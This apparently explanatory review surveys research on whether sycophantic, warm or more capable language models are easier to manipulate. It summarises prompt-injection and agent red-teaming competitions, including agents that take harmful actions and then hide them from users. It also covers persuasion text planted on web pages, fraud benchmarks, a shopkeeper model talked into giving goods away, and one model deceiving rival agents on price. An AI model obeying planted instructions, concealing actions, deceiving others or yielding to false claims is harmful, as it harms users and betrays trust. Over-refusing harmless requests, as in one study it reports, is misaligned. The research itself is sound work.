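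This does not establish that a kinder, more conscientious character makes a model harder to jailbreak. When Merzouk and colleagues reversed the training, so that the model learned to agree with the unpleasant statements and disagree with the pleasant ones, it also eventually refused almost all plain harmful requests. Versions trained on shuffled answers or on traits unrelated to safety did the same. These versions also lost much of their general knowledge, and a less capable model is less able to give harmful help.

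The right traits helped preserve the model's abilities. At the same level of safety, the main version scored at least 19% higher than any other version on a short test of knowledge. Merzouk and colleagues ran these comparisons only on plain requests, so the content of the traits could still matter for resistance to attacks. Part of the gain may come from general caution, since the trained model refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 53% before training.

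## Are agreeable, warm and sycophantic models easier to manipulate?

Agreeable personas did not consistently make models easier to jailbreak, but a tendency to please could still cause other failures. A model that is too eager to please would agree with a user's mistakes, go along with a crowd and grant requests that it should refuse, so this tendency is perhaps the most intuitive explanation of why some models are easy to manipulate.

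Agreeableness, warmth and sycophancy are easy to confuse. Agreeableness is a broad personality trait, warmth is mostly tone, and sycophancy is putting agreement ahead of accuracy. Someone can be warm without being sycophantic, as when a doctor warmly tells a patient that he is wrong.

If one general tendency to yield caused all these failures, models that yield more on one test should also yield more on others. In the simplest version of this idea, each test reflects the general tendency plus something specific to that test. Then:

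correlation between two tests = first test's correlation with the general tendency × second test's correlation with it

If both tests correlate at .8 with the general tendency, they should correlate at .64 with each other. If both correlate with it at .4, they should correlate at only .16 with each other. Training that strengthens the tendency should also make every failure more common.

### Agreeable characters agree more

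*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small open models playing 275 characters. Each model first rated every character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, which gave the character an agreeableness score. The model then played the character and replied to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. A keyword search scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement or 0 for disagreement.

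In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The table gives average agreement scores for five of the models, multiplied by 100. The last column shows the estimated gap between the more and less agreeable halves of the characters, based on the published effect sizes and standard deviations.

| Model | Correlation | Default assistant | Average character | Gap in points |
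|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .87 | 36 | 5 | +8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | .85 | 12 | 6 | +5 |
| Mistral 7B | .57 | 46 | 29 | +8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −.20 | 37 | 59 | −5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −.48 | 39 | 40 | −2 |

On Llama, agreeableness accounts for about 75% of the variation between characters, but that variation is small. Giving the model any character at all made much more difference, cutting its average score by 31 points. (The largest effect in the results table is 1.28 standard deviations, for OLMo. The abstract gives 2.33, which does not appear in the table.)

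In all nine models with a positive correlation, the average character was less sycophantic than the default assistant. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-defined character helps the model keep to its position. Alternatively, the characters may sometimes have agreed in words that the scoring program didn't recognise.

The four exceptions are weak evidence against a link. GPT-OSS 20B gave nearly the same score for every character, so its correlation of −.48 reflects a difference of only about two points. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything. It also gave all the characters similar agreeableness ratings, as did Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B, which makes any correlation hard to find.

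The positive results are also less informative than they look. Some of the descriptions portray accommodating people, so the correlation partly shows that models follow descriptions. Like the questionnaire results of Serapio-García and colleagues, it comes from comparing runs of the same model rather than different models. The messages also had no correct answers, so a model could agree with them without accepting a falsehood.

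### Yielding to one user and to a group

In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions while either a single user confidently stated a wrong answer or three AI agents agreed on it. Models that gave in more often to the user also tended to give in more often to the group. The correlation was .56, so the two rates shared 31% of their variation.

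With only 15 models, that correlation is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval can be worked out in three steps:

1. Convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped: ½ × ln((1 + .56) ÷ (1 − .56)) = 0.63.
2. Calculate the margin of error: 1.96 ÷ √(15 − 3) = 0.57.
3. Convert the two ends, 0.06 and 1.19, back to correlations, which gives .06 and .83.

The result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no relation to a very strong one, with shared variation between less than 1% and about 69%. If both kinds of yielding reflect one general tendency equally, each correlates with it at about .75 (the square root of .56), but that correlation could be anywhere from .25 to .91.

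Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent. Several belong to the same families, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and InternLM, and models in the same family are likely to behave alike. Both tests also used the same questions, so a model that was unsure of the answers might give in on both without any special tendency to please.

### Social push against prior knowledge

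Zhang and Chen explain yielding as a competition between two quantities. Both are based on the raw score, *L*, that a model gives each possible answer before it converts the scores into probabilities:

social push = *L*(false answer, with pressure) − *L*(false answer, without pressure)

prior knowledge = *L*(true answer, without pressure) − *L*(false answer, without pressure)

One proposed explanation is that a model yields when the social push toward a false answer is greater than the model's prior knowledge favoring the true one. Suppose that without pressure the true answer scores 8 and the false one 5, so prior knowledge favors the true answer by 3 points. If a confident user raises the false answer's score to 9, the push is 4 points and the model yields. If the user raises it only to 7, the push is 2 points and the model keeps its answer.

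A model may yield to pressure because it couldn't answer the question reliably to begin with, or because the pressure had a strong effect even though it could. Only the second case resembles a disposition to please.

However, the rule comes close to restating the outcome. If pressure leaves the true answer's score unchanged, a push greater than prior knowledge means that the false answer has the higher score, so the model will usually choose it, whatever the cause. Zhang and Chen found that a straight line on a plot of the two quantities correctly separated 73% of yielding and resisting cases on Llama-3.1-8B, 86% on Qwen2.5-7B and 90% on InternLM3-8B. These figures don't show that one could predict yielding in advance, because researchers can measure the social push only after applying the pressure.

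A model's confidence before the pressure predicted whether it would give in, but it protected the three models to very different degrees. InternLM3-8B almost never gave in once the true answer's probability exceeded the false one's by more than 0.6. Under strong group pressure, Qwen2.5-7B gave in more than 60% of the time even when it had been almost certain. It was also much more vulnerable to the group than to a single user, which is hard to explain by one general tendency to give in.

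*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which also separates ignorance from sycophancy, compared models across six languages and found that they tended to show more true sycophancy in languages where their answers were more accurate. If ignorance were the only cause, the pattern should be reversed. But a model with more correct answers also has more of them to abandon, so the result may depend on how sycophancy is counted.

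Zhang and Chen also looked for a shared cause inside the three models. Pressure from a user and pressure from a group shifted their activations in broadly similar directions. But both kinds of pressure also presented the model with a wrong answer, which could cause a similar shift by itself. A control that mentioned the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone would help rule this out.

### Training models to be warmer

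In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth causes models to yield to users, which correlations can't show, by changing the warmth of five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to make the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer while preserving the facts, then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

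The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap rose to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. It also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness, but narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

Most of the 11-point increase in errors would have arisen without the false belief. If the original model made errors on 20% of plain questions and 40% of questions with a false belief attached, the warm model would make errors on about 27% and 51%. Adding the false belief would therefore raise the error rate by 24 points in the warm model, compared with 20 in the original. Warmth made the models somewhat easier to mislead, but it mainly made them less accurate.

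Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. If training in general caused the errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were always below the warm models'.

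Despite these errors, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This is direct evidence against a single disposition to please, which should have made the models more likely both to accept falsehoods and to grant harmful requests. A warm model can affirm a user's mistaken belief and still refuse a harmful request, because it can refuse kindly.

The harmful requests in this experiment used no influence tactic, so they tested only baseline compliance, which can stay near zero even if refusals have weakened. The training data also deliberately included refusals, to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can become warmer and less accurate without refusing less, but other ways of adding warmth might still weaken refusals.

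### Was warmth really the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that most of the damage comes from the conversations used in training. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models on either the original replies or warm versions.

| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
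|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthful answers | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, truthful answers | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1, truthful answers | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, safe replies | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1, safe replies | 90% | 89% | 86% |

The original replies, without added warmth, reduced truthfulness at least as much as the warm ones did. Neither set consistently made the models less safe than the other.

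Differences between the two controls may explain why this seems to contradict the cold-style control. Shi and colleagues used replies from the collection unchanged, whereas the cold replies were GPT-4o rewrites. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study that used the cold replies, reports that GPT-4o made them by removing the warmth from the warm replies. Rewriting by a stronger model may have improved them. A direct style might also help accuracy, in which case comparing warm models with cold ones would exaggerate the harm from warmth. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which could have done more damage whatever the tone.

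Warmth still seems to matter sometimes. Shi and colleagues trained other versions of the models on replies whose tone suited the topic, such as warm for emotional support and direct for mathematics. Models trained to be warm everywhere scored 3 to 29 points lower than these versions in all six comparisons on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. But in one of the two training datasets, the suitable tone included firmness towards users' mistakes, so the versions trained on those replies had more direct practice at resisting.

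Telling a model to be warm avoids the side effects of training it to be. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with three models, accuracy often fell, though less consistently than after training. Shi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model and task. The same kind of instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, which Shi and colleagues suggest may be because the long instruction helped Llama to reason. Warmth therefore probably contributes to some errors, but the average of 7.4 points is not a reliable estimate of its effect on models in general.

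### Warm training and harmful requests

The strongest evidence that warmth can weaken refusals comes from Cheung and Yang's *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on several sets of empathetic conversations, then tested them with 300 harmful requests. Training on one well-known set raised compliance from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 60% to 88% in Mistral-7B and from 37% to 59% in SmolLM3-3B. Compliance fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, which had complied with 94% of the requests before training.

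But training on another set, of emotional-support conversations, lowered compliance in two of the models. So the effect depended on the content of the conversations as well as their empathy. The experiment also had no neutral training set, so some of the increases may have come from further training alone.

A second experiment kept the source conversations the same and changed how GPT-4o rewrote them. Warm replies raised compliance with the 300 requests in two of the four models. In a separate test with six kinds of attack, they raised the rate of harmful replies in only one model. That test checked only for signs of refusal, so it may have missed some unusually friendly refusals.

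Cheung and Yang then made the users in the training conversations disagreeable and had the assistant respond warmly and calm the situation. Training on these conversations made all four models warmer and still lowered their rates on both tests below the original levels. Cheung and Yang acknowledge that this result is partly circular, because they chose disagreeableness for giving the best results for Llama on one of the same tests. The improvement on the other three models is therefore better evidence than Llama's.

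This does not mean that disagreeable models are safer, because the users were the disagreeable ones and the models learned to stay friendly with them. In the persona experiments described earlier, Li, Yang and colleagues told the models themselves to be disagreeable, and unsafe replies became much more common. How a warm model learns to respond to pressure from a user seems to matter more than warmth itself.

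### Is sycophancy one disposition?

Tests of sycophancy often disagree, and a sycophancy score could predict other kinds of manipulation only if they broadly agreed. In Shah and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36 out of 100 for agreement as a default assistant, but it chose the sycophantic answer about 96% of the time on the test that Shi and colleagues used. The first test scored free replies by key words, while the second made the model choose between fixed answers. The same model can therefore look moderately or almost completely sycophantic depending on the test's format.

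Tests of sycophancy can differ in how they rank models as well as in the levels they report. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) reports that the parts of another benchmark, Syco-bench, correlate with one another at less than .3. The parts measure whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute, mirrors the user's views, judges ideas by who proposed them and accepts delusions. If each part reflected a general sycophantic tendency equally, its correlation with that tendency would be below about .55.

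Human ratings also suggest this. When Rehani and colleagues tested their scale on new conversations, three separate but related factors, one for each group of statements, fitted the ratings significantly better than a single factor. The three groups still had enough in common to support an overall score. But the ratings measure how people perceive sycophancy, not what causes it.

Whether a model yields also depends on how far the other view is from its own and whether the group is unanimous. In the moral dilemmas of *Beyond Sycophancy*, models moved much further towards a view close to their own than towards a distant one. In 157 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved towards a view at least four steps away on a seven-point scale. The more capable models tended to resist a majority but yield to a unanimous group. Distance had little effect on factual questions, so yielding on moral questions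 may be a poor guide to yielding on facts.

Some tests also show no difference between models. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes UNESCO-backed research in which every model abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back, though the models might still differ in how many challenges they withstand. Models differ much more clearly in how often they follow a single false claim from a supposed expert. Celebi and colleagues found rates from 4% to 94% across 22 models.

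### Flattery and failure to refuse

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) collected 8,830 replies from eight versions of Google's Gemini to 350 prompts, some requesting praise or agreement and others requesting help with something unethical. A judge model rated each reply for sycophancy and for how far it refused. Whether the model refused or complied accounted for only 29% of the variation in sycophancy.

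The overlap is smaller than one would expect, given that a single judge rated both qualities. The relation may be weak partly because the prompts were of different kinds, and many asked for nothing harmful, so there was nothing to refuse.

Without special instructions, the models scored 3.27 out of 5 for sycophancy when users sought praise for their intellect or abilities, and 1.72 when users proposed something unethical. Despite this difference in average scores, both kinds of sycophancy could have a common cause, and the models that flatter most could also be the ones that help most with unethical plans. Comparing the models' rankings on the two kinds of prompt could show whether this is so, but eight related versions of Gemini are too few to give a clear answer.

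A short system prompt telling the models to challenge false premises cut their sycophancy score on praise-seeking prompts from 3.27 to 1.28. A company's instructions can therefore matter more than differences between models.

### One tendency, several, or too little data?

The evidence fits several loosely related tendencies better than one strong disposition to please. The tendencies to yield to a user and to yield to a group probably overlap, and warmth can make a model more likely to accept a falsehood. The tendency to grant forbidden requests seems more separate, since warmth training can leave refusals intact. But no study discussed here measures sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks or fraud separately across many models, so a weak general disposition to please remains possible.

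The title of *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests that one remedy helps with both problems. They may share a cause, such as the model responding to parts of a prompt that should make no difference, but one treatment can also help with two separate problems.

A direct test for a general tendency to yield would need at least four measures, because a single factor can almost always reproduce the correlations among two or three. The measures could include how often models accept false claims, grant forbidden requests, fall for scams and obey planted instructions. The test would also need many more models. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .5 between two measures would require about 29 independent models, and a correlation of .3 would require about 85.

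## Are more capable models harder to manipulate or defraud?

If obliging models turn out to be easier to manipulate, something other than their obligingness may be the cause. Models also differ in capability (how well they do difficult tasks), whether they reason before answering, and who trained them. Any of these could produce differences that look like differences in disposition.

### Why capability could help or hurt

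A capable model should be harder to deceive because it knows more about how honest people and companies behave. It may notice that an invoice doesn't match the order, or that a stranger has no authority to ask for a refund. But it can also follow an attacker's instructions that a weaker model would misread, and developers train it to follow instructions well.

Both arguments can be right at once, as in McGuire's two-step account of human influence. For an agent there is a third step, because it also has to carry out the action:

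chance of harm = chance of understanding × chance of yielding × chance of completing the action

A more capable agent can be harder to persuade and still do more harm, because it understands more manipulative messages and completes more of the actions it attempts. Suppose a weak agent understands half of the manipulative messages it receives, yields to 60% of those, and completes half of the actions it then attempts. It does harm 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). If a stronger agent understands 90% of the messages, yields to only 30% of those, and completes 90% of the actions, it does harm about 24% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9).

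### Two public competitions

The largest tests of many models under the same conditions are two public competitions on Gray Swan AI's online platform. Participants won prizes for making AI agents break their rules and did not know which model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second.

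| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Source of the attack | The user, or material the agent reads | Material the agent reads |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

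In the first competition, every model failed at least once on every type of misbehaviour tested. Attacks by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in other material succeeded in 27.1%. (These rates are probably higher than the one in the table because a session could include several attempts.) The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One attack per type of misbehaviour produced 20% to 60% of the types, depending on the model, and ten per type produced nearly all of them on most models.

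In the second competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. The published figures imply that Opus took the action about 2% of the time and hid it in 24% of those cases. The attack success rate was therefore 17 times as high for Gemini as for Opus, but Gemini took the harmful action only about eight times as often and was also more likely to hide it afterward.

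Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack (*r* = −.31), but the correlation was not significant. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.74 to .29, so capability could be strongly protective or slightly harmful. The correlation in the first competition was also limited and in the same direction, with clear exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored higher on ability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

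### Attacks that work on many models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether models share weaknesses by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two new ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. The same pattern appeared in the first competition, where models from the same developer also tended to fail to the same attacks.

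This suggests that attacks differ in strength and that models can be placed roughly on a common scale of robustness. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use on others.

The reruns may also overstate how well newer models resist attacks. Of the attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the collection included attacks that people had developed against the older model, while nobody had yet tried to tailor one to the newer model. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore disappear once attackers do.

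### Developer and reasoning

Who trained a model seems to matter more for its resistance to attacks than how capable it is. In the second competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The Claude and GPT models all had low rates. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were also more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5.

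The developer alone doesn't explain much, though, because developers can differ in their training data, refusal standards, practice against attacks and the dispositions their training produces. Practice could be important, since the organisers give each participating company the attacks that worked on its own models. A company that trains on them may do better in the next competition without making its models more suspicious in general. To find out whether a disposition matters, researchers would have to compare models from one developer that differ in that disposition but have had similar practice.

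The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more robust is mixed. In the first competition, letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before acting made it marginally more robust, and longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini. In the reruns from the second competition, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on a version of Kimi K2 that reasons and 35% on one that doesn't. The true difference may be larger, because only the reasoning version had taken part in the competition and faced attacks tailored to it. Dziemian and colleagues turned reasoning off for most of the other models, so the results may not apply to how people normally use those models.

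### When better agents do more harm

The strongest evidence that greater capability can make models easier to manipulate comes from Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. They built five teams of agents for jobs such as planning travel and writing software, then made one agent in each team hostile and had it try to get the other agents to carry out one of 238 harmful actions. Across the models they tested, those that did better work were more vulnerable. The hostile agent succeeded 68% of the time when the team ran on a small Llama model and 82% when it ran on a larger one. It succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 76% with GPT-4.1.

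However, the hostile agent ran on the same model as its targets, so a more capable target also faced a more capable manipulator. Nöther and colleagues ran two other attacks that used a fixed text, which help separate these effects. They tested these attacks on all but the two OpenAI models, six of the eight in total. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Hostile colleague | Fixed text from the user | Fixed text from a tool |
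|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 82 | 64 | 31 |
| Mistral | 59 | 58 | 38 |
| Command-R | 49 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 71 | 60 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | 40 | 41 | 38 |

The larger Llama was still more vulnerable when the text came from the user, by 12 points instead of 14, so a cleverer attacker can't be the whole explanation. When the text came from a tool, the gap was only three points, and the larger model did better in two of the four settings. By contrast, Qwen3, which is newer and reasons before it answers, was less vulnerable than Qwen2.5 to all three attacks.

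Reasoning did not protect Qwen3 in every task. The hostile agent succeeded 13% of the time when agents debated the answer to a question, the lowest rate of any model, but 95% of the time when they planned travel, the highest rate.

Nöther and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, so a small Llama model that agreed to do it but used the wrong tool would count as robust. Evaluators could allow for this by having the system's rightful owner request the same action in a harmless setting. If an agent completes it 60% of the time for its owner and 30% of the time under attack, the attack succeeds half as often as a legitimate instruction. That ratio would be a fairer basis for comparing strong and weak agents than the raw 30%.

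### Recognising fraud as an adviser and as a target

These attacks mostly tried to take control of an agent, whereas in a fraud the model stays in control but makes a bad decision. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on fraudulent services, impersonation, phishing, fake job postings and online relationships. Its 8,564 samples, half in English and half in Chinese, consist of 2,141 fraudulent messages based on real cases, plus three follow-ups for each that added credibility, then urgency, then emotional appeal.

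Each model saw the messages in two settings. In one, it acted as an assistant and advised a user who had received the message. In the other, it played the role of the recipient and said what it would do. The table shows how often some of the models identified and rejected the fraud.

| Model | All frauds | Impersonation, as assistant | Impersonation, in a role | Fake jobs, as assistant | Fake jobs, in a role |
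|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 100% | 95% | 98% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 96% | 77% | 77% | 1% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 95% | 62% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 64% | 85% | 54% | 86% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 58% | 80% | 44% | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-3-turbo | 39% | 69% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

These models are now old, but the comparisons between them are still useful. A Llama model about 50 times as large as another did only about five points better overall. The two Claude models ranked first and second, and the smaller one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, beat GPT-4o by 13 points. The reasoning model o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering.

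The role made far more difference than size. In a role, 11 of the 15 models rejected fewer than 2% of the fake jobs. Yang and colleagues based the roles on the people each fraud typically targets, so the models may have accepted the jobs because they were playing the part well, not because they were fooled. A company that gives its agent a personality would still have reason to worry, since the agent could lose money either way.

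*Fraud-R1* provides less evidence about repeated pressure than its design suggests. It sent a model a follow-up only if the model asked for more details, and it ended the conversation once the model accepted or rejected the offer. The share of frauds rejected could therefore only rise from round to round, and it rose more slowly when models were playing a role. The rise shows that some hesitant models eventually recognised the fraud, but not whether pressure wears down a model that has already said no. A model that was still asking questions after four rounds counted as a failure, even though it had given nothing away.

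Every message in the test was fraudulent, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Most models did better in English than in Chinese, which suggests that understanding a message helps a model recognize fraud. But in the tests of Indian languages described earlier, jailbreaks worked better in the languages that models knew best. Understanding a language can therefore help a model resist fraud while making it easier to jailbreak.

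### Persuasion on web pages

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested persuasion attacks on agents that browse the web. They copied six popular websites and gave agents 18 ordinary tasks, such as checking a calendar. Text planted on the pages combined one of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five techniques known to work on language models, which made 630 combinations per model across the 18 tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked something that took it to the attacker's site.

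| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that models that stick to their task well are harder to exploit. Among the top five models in the table, ability and attack success do correlate at about −.73, but adding Llama 4 Maverick brings the correlation to −.02. Llama was bad at the tasks but still resisted most attacks, perhaps because it often failed to act on what it read. The most vulnerable models were in the middle, as McGuire's formula would predict if weak models miss the message and strong ones recognize the deception. Six models are too few to establish this pattern, but they show how one incompetent model can hide or create a correlation.

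Seventy-one attacks worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 35 expected if the two models' failures were unrelated. Attacks on the stronger model again seemed to transfer better, since those 71 were 89% of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 but only 26% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. However, the percentages differ only because more attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Attacks that used the principle of social proof succeeded about 32% of the time across all models, and those that used unity about 18%. Unity had the second-largest effect in the chat experiments of Meincke and colleagues, which is another sign that the ranking of principles depends on wording and setting. Korgul and colleagues also found that different principles worked best on different models, but the 80 successes on GPT-5 were spread over seven principles, so some of that variation must be chance.

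Small changes to the page mattered more than the choice of model. In a controlled comparison on one task, changing the type of page element that carried the text cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 40 points, from 46% to 6%. The best and worst models in the main test differed by 30 points. Every attack combined persuasion with a technical trick, so the results don't show how much the persuasion contributed.

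### Buying and bargaining

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft simulation, examines how agents trade. Some agents shop on behalf of customers who want a particular meal or service, and others represent restaurants and contractors. In the manipulation tests, some businesses used false credentials, claims of popularity, appeals to fear or planted instructions to attract payments.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these manipulation attempts, according to DIGIT. InfoQ (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave way only to strong planted instructions, which diverted every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Ordinary persuasion also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, which are much smaller models. Yet GPT-OSS-20b had got better results for its customers than GPT-4o in the simulated restaurants, so its skill at shopping evidently didn't protect it from persuasion.

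In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues later reduced the market to one buyer and one seller. Each item was worth $4 to the seller, so any lower price was a loss. The researchers used encyclopedia articles to generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies, many of which a human seller would find absurd, and had GPT-5 use them as the buyer. The seller made a loss in 0.2% of negotiations when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% on GPT-5 and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B.

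When GPT-5 bargained with itself without these strategies, it made no losses in 1,000 rounds, so the 0.5% is close to a true measure of its susceptibility. Huang and colleagues describe this baseline only for GPT-5, and some of Qwen3-4B's losses may come from bad bargaining rather than manipulation.

The models resisted familiar tactics well and sometimes named them in their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the absurd strategies worked because training data contains few examples of them, so a helpful model engages with the story instead of dismissing it. This would explain how both arguments about capability can hold, since a model can recognize tactics from its training and still be misled by new ones because it tries to make sense of whatever it is told.

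### A model as shopkeeper

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with real stock and customers. The first model to run it, Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. It found suppliers, set prices and chatted with staff, who soon talked it into offering discount codes, lower prices and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

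Anthropic thought that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests immediately. It also blamed a lack of suitable tools and instructions. For example, the model often quoted prices without first checking what an item cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the shopkeeper better tools, such as records of customers and of what each item had cost. It also made the model check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, but it changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so it's unclear from the experiment how much each contributed.

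Adding a manager helped less. This second agent ran on the same model and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. An overseer with the same dispositions as the agent it oversees may be easy to persuade in the same way.

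The shopkeeper remained open to manipulation. An employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted a certain way, and it ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive of the business. Anthropic also noticed that its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the apparent improvement. When it lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters who had no such fatigue talked the shopkeeper into giving away a games console, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

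Such failures now matter outside experiments. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year.

Newer models can still fall for each other's deceptions. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July 2026 simulation by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. Sol persuaded the others to agree on a minimum price of $2.15 for water, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it accused Sol of manipulation and matched the lower price. This single episode can't show how often Opus 5 or Kimi K3 would be deceived.

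### Does resistance to jailbreaks carry over to fraud?

A model that resists attacks in a competition may still be easy to manipulate when it runs a shop. Sonnet 3.7, the first shopkeeper, was one of the most robust models in the first competition. In the shop, it refused employees' orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but the same employees still got free goods from it. Sonnet 4.5 had an attack success rate of only 1.0% in the second competition, but the shop remained easy to manipulate after it took over.

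One explanation is that safety training teaches a model to refuse certain kinds of request, such as requests for dangerous instructions. Requests for discounts are different because a shopkeeper may properly grant some of them. The model therefore has to judge whether a particular customer deserves a discount, and it can't tell from the request alone. That would leave more room for a disposition to please to influence its decision.

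The contrast may also be partly due to how the results were recorded. The competitions counted successes per attempt, while accounts of the shop described successful manipulations without counting the failed attempts. Even a model that rarely gives in will probably do so eventually if people keep trying, and Anthropic's staff had months. This could explain the shopkeeper's more spectacular failures, but it probably doesn't explain all of the discounts, because they were so frequent.

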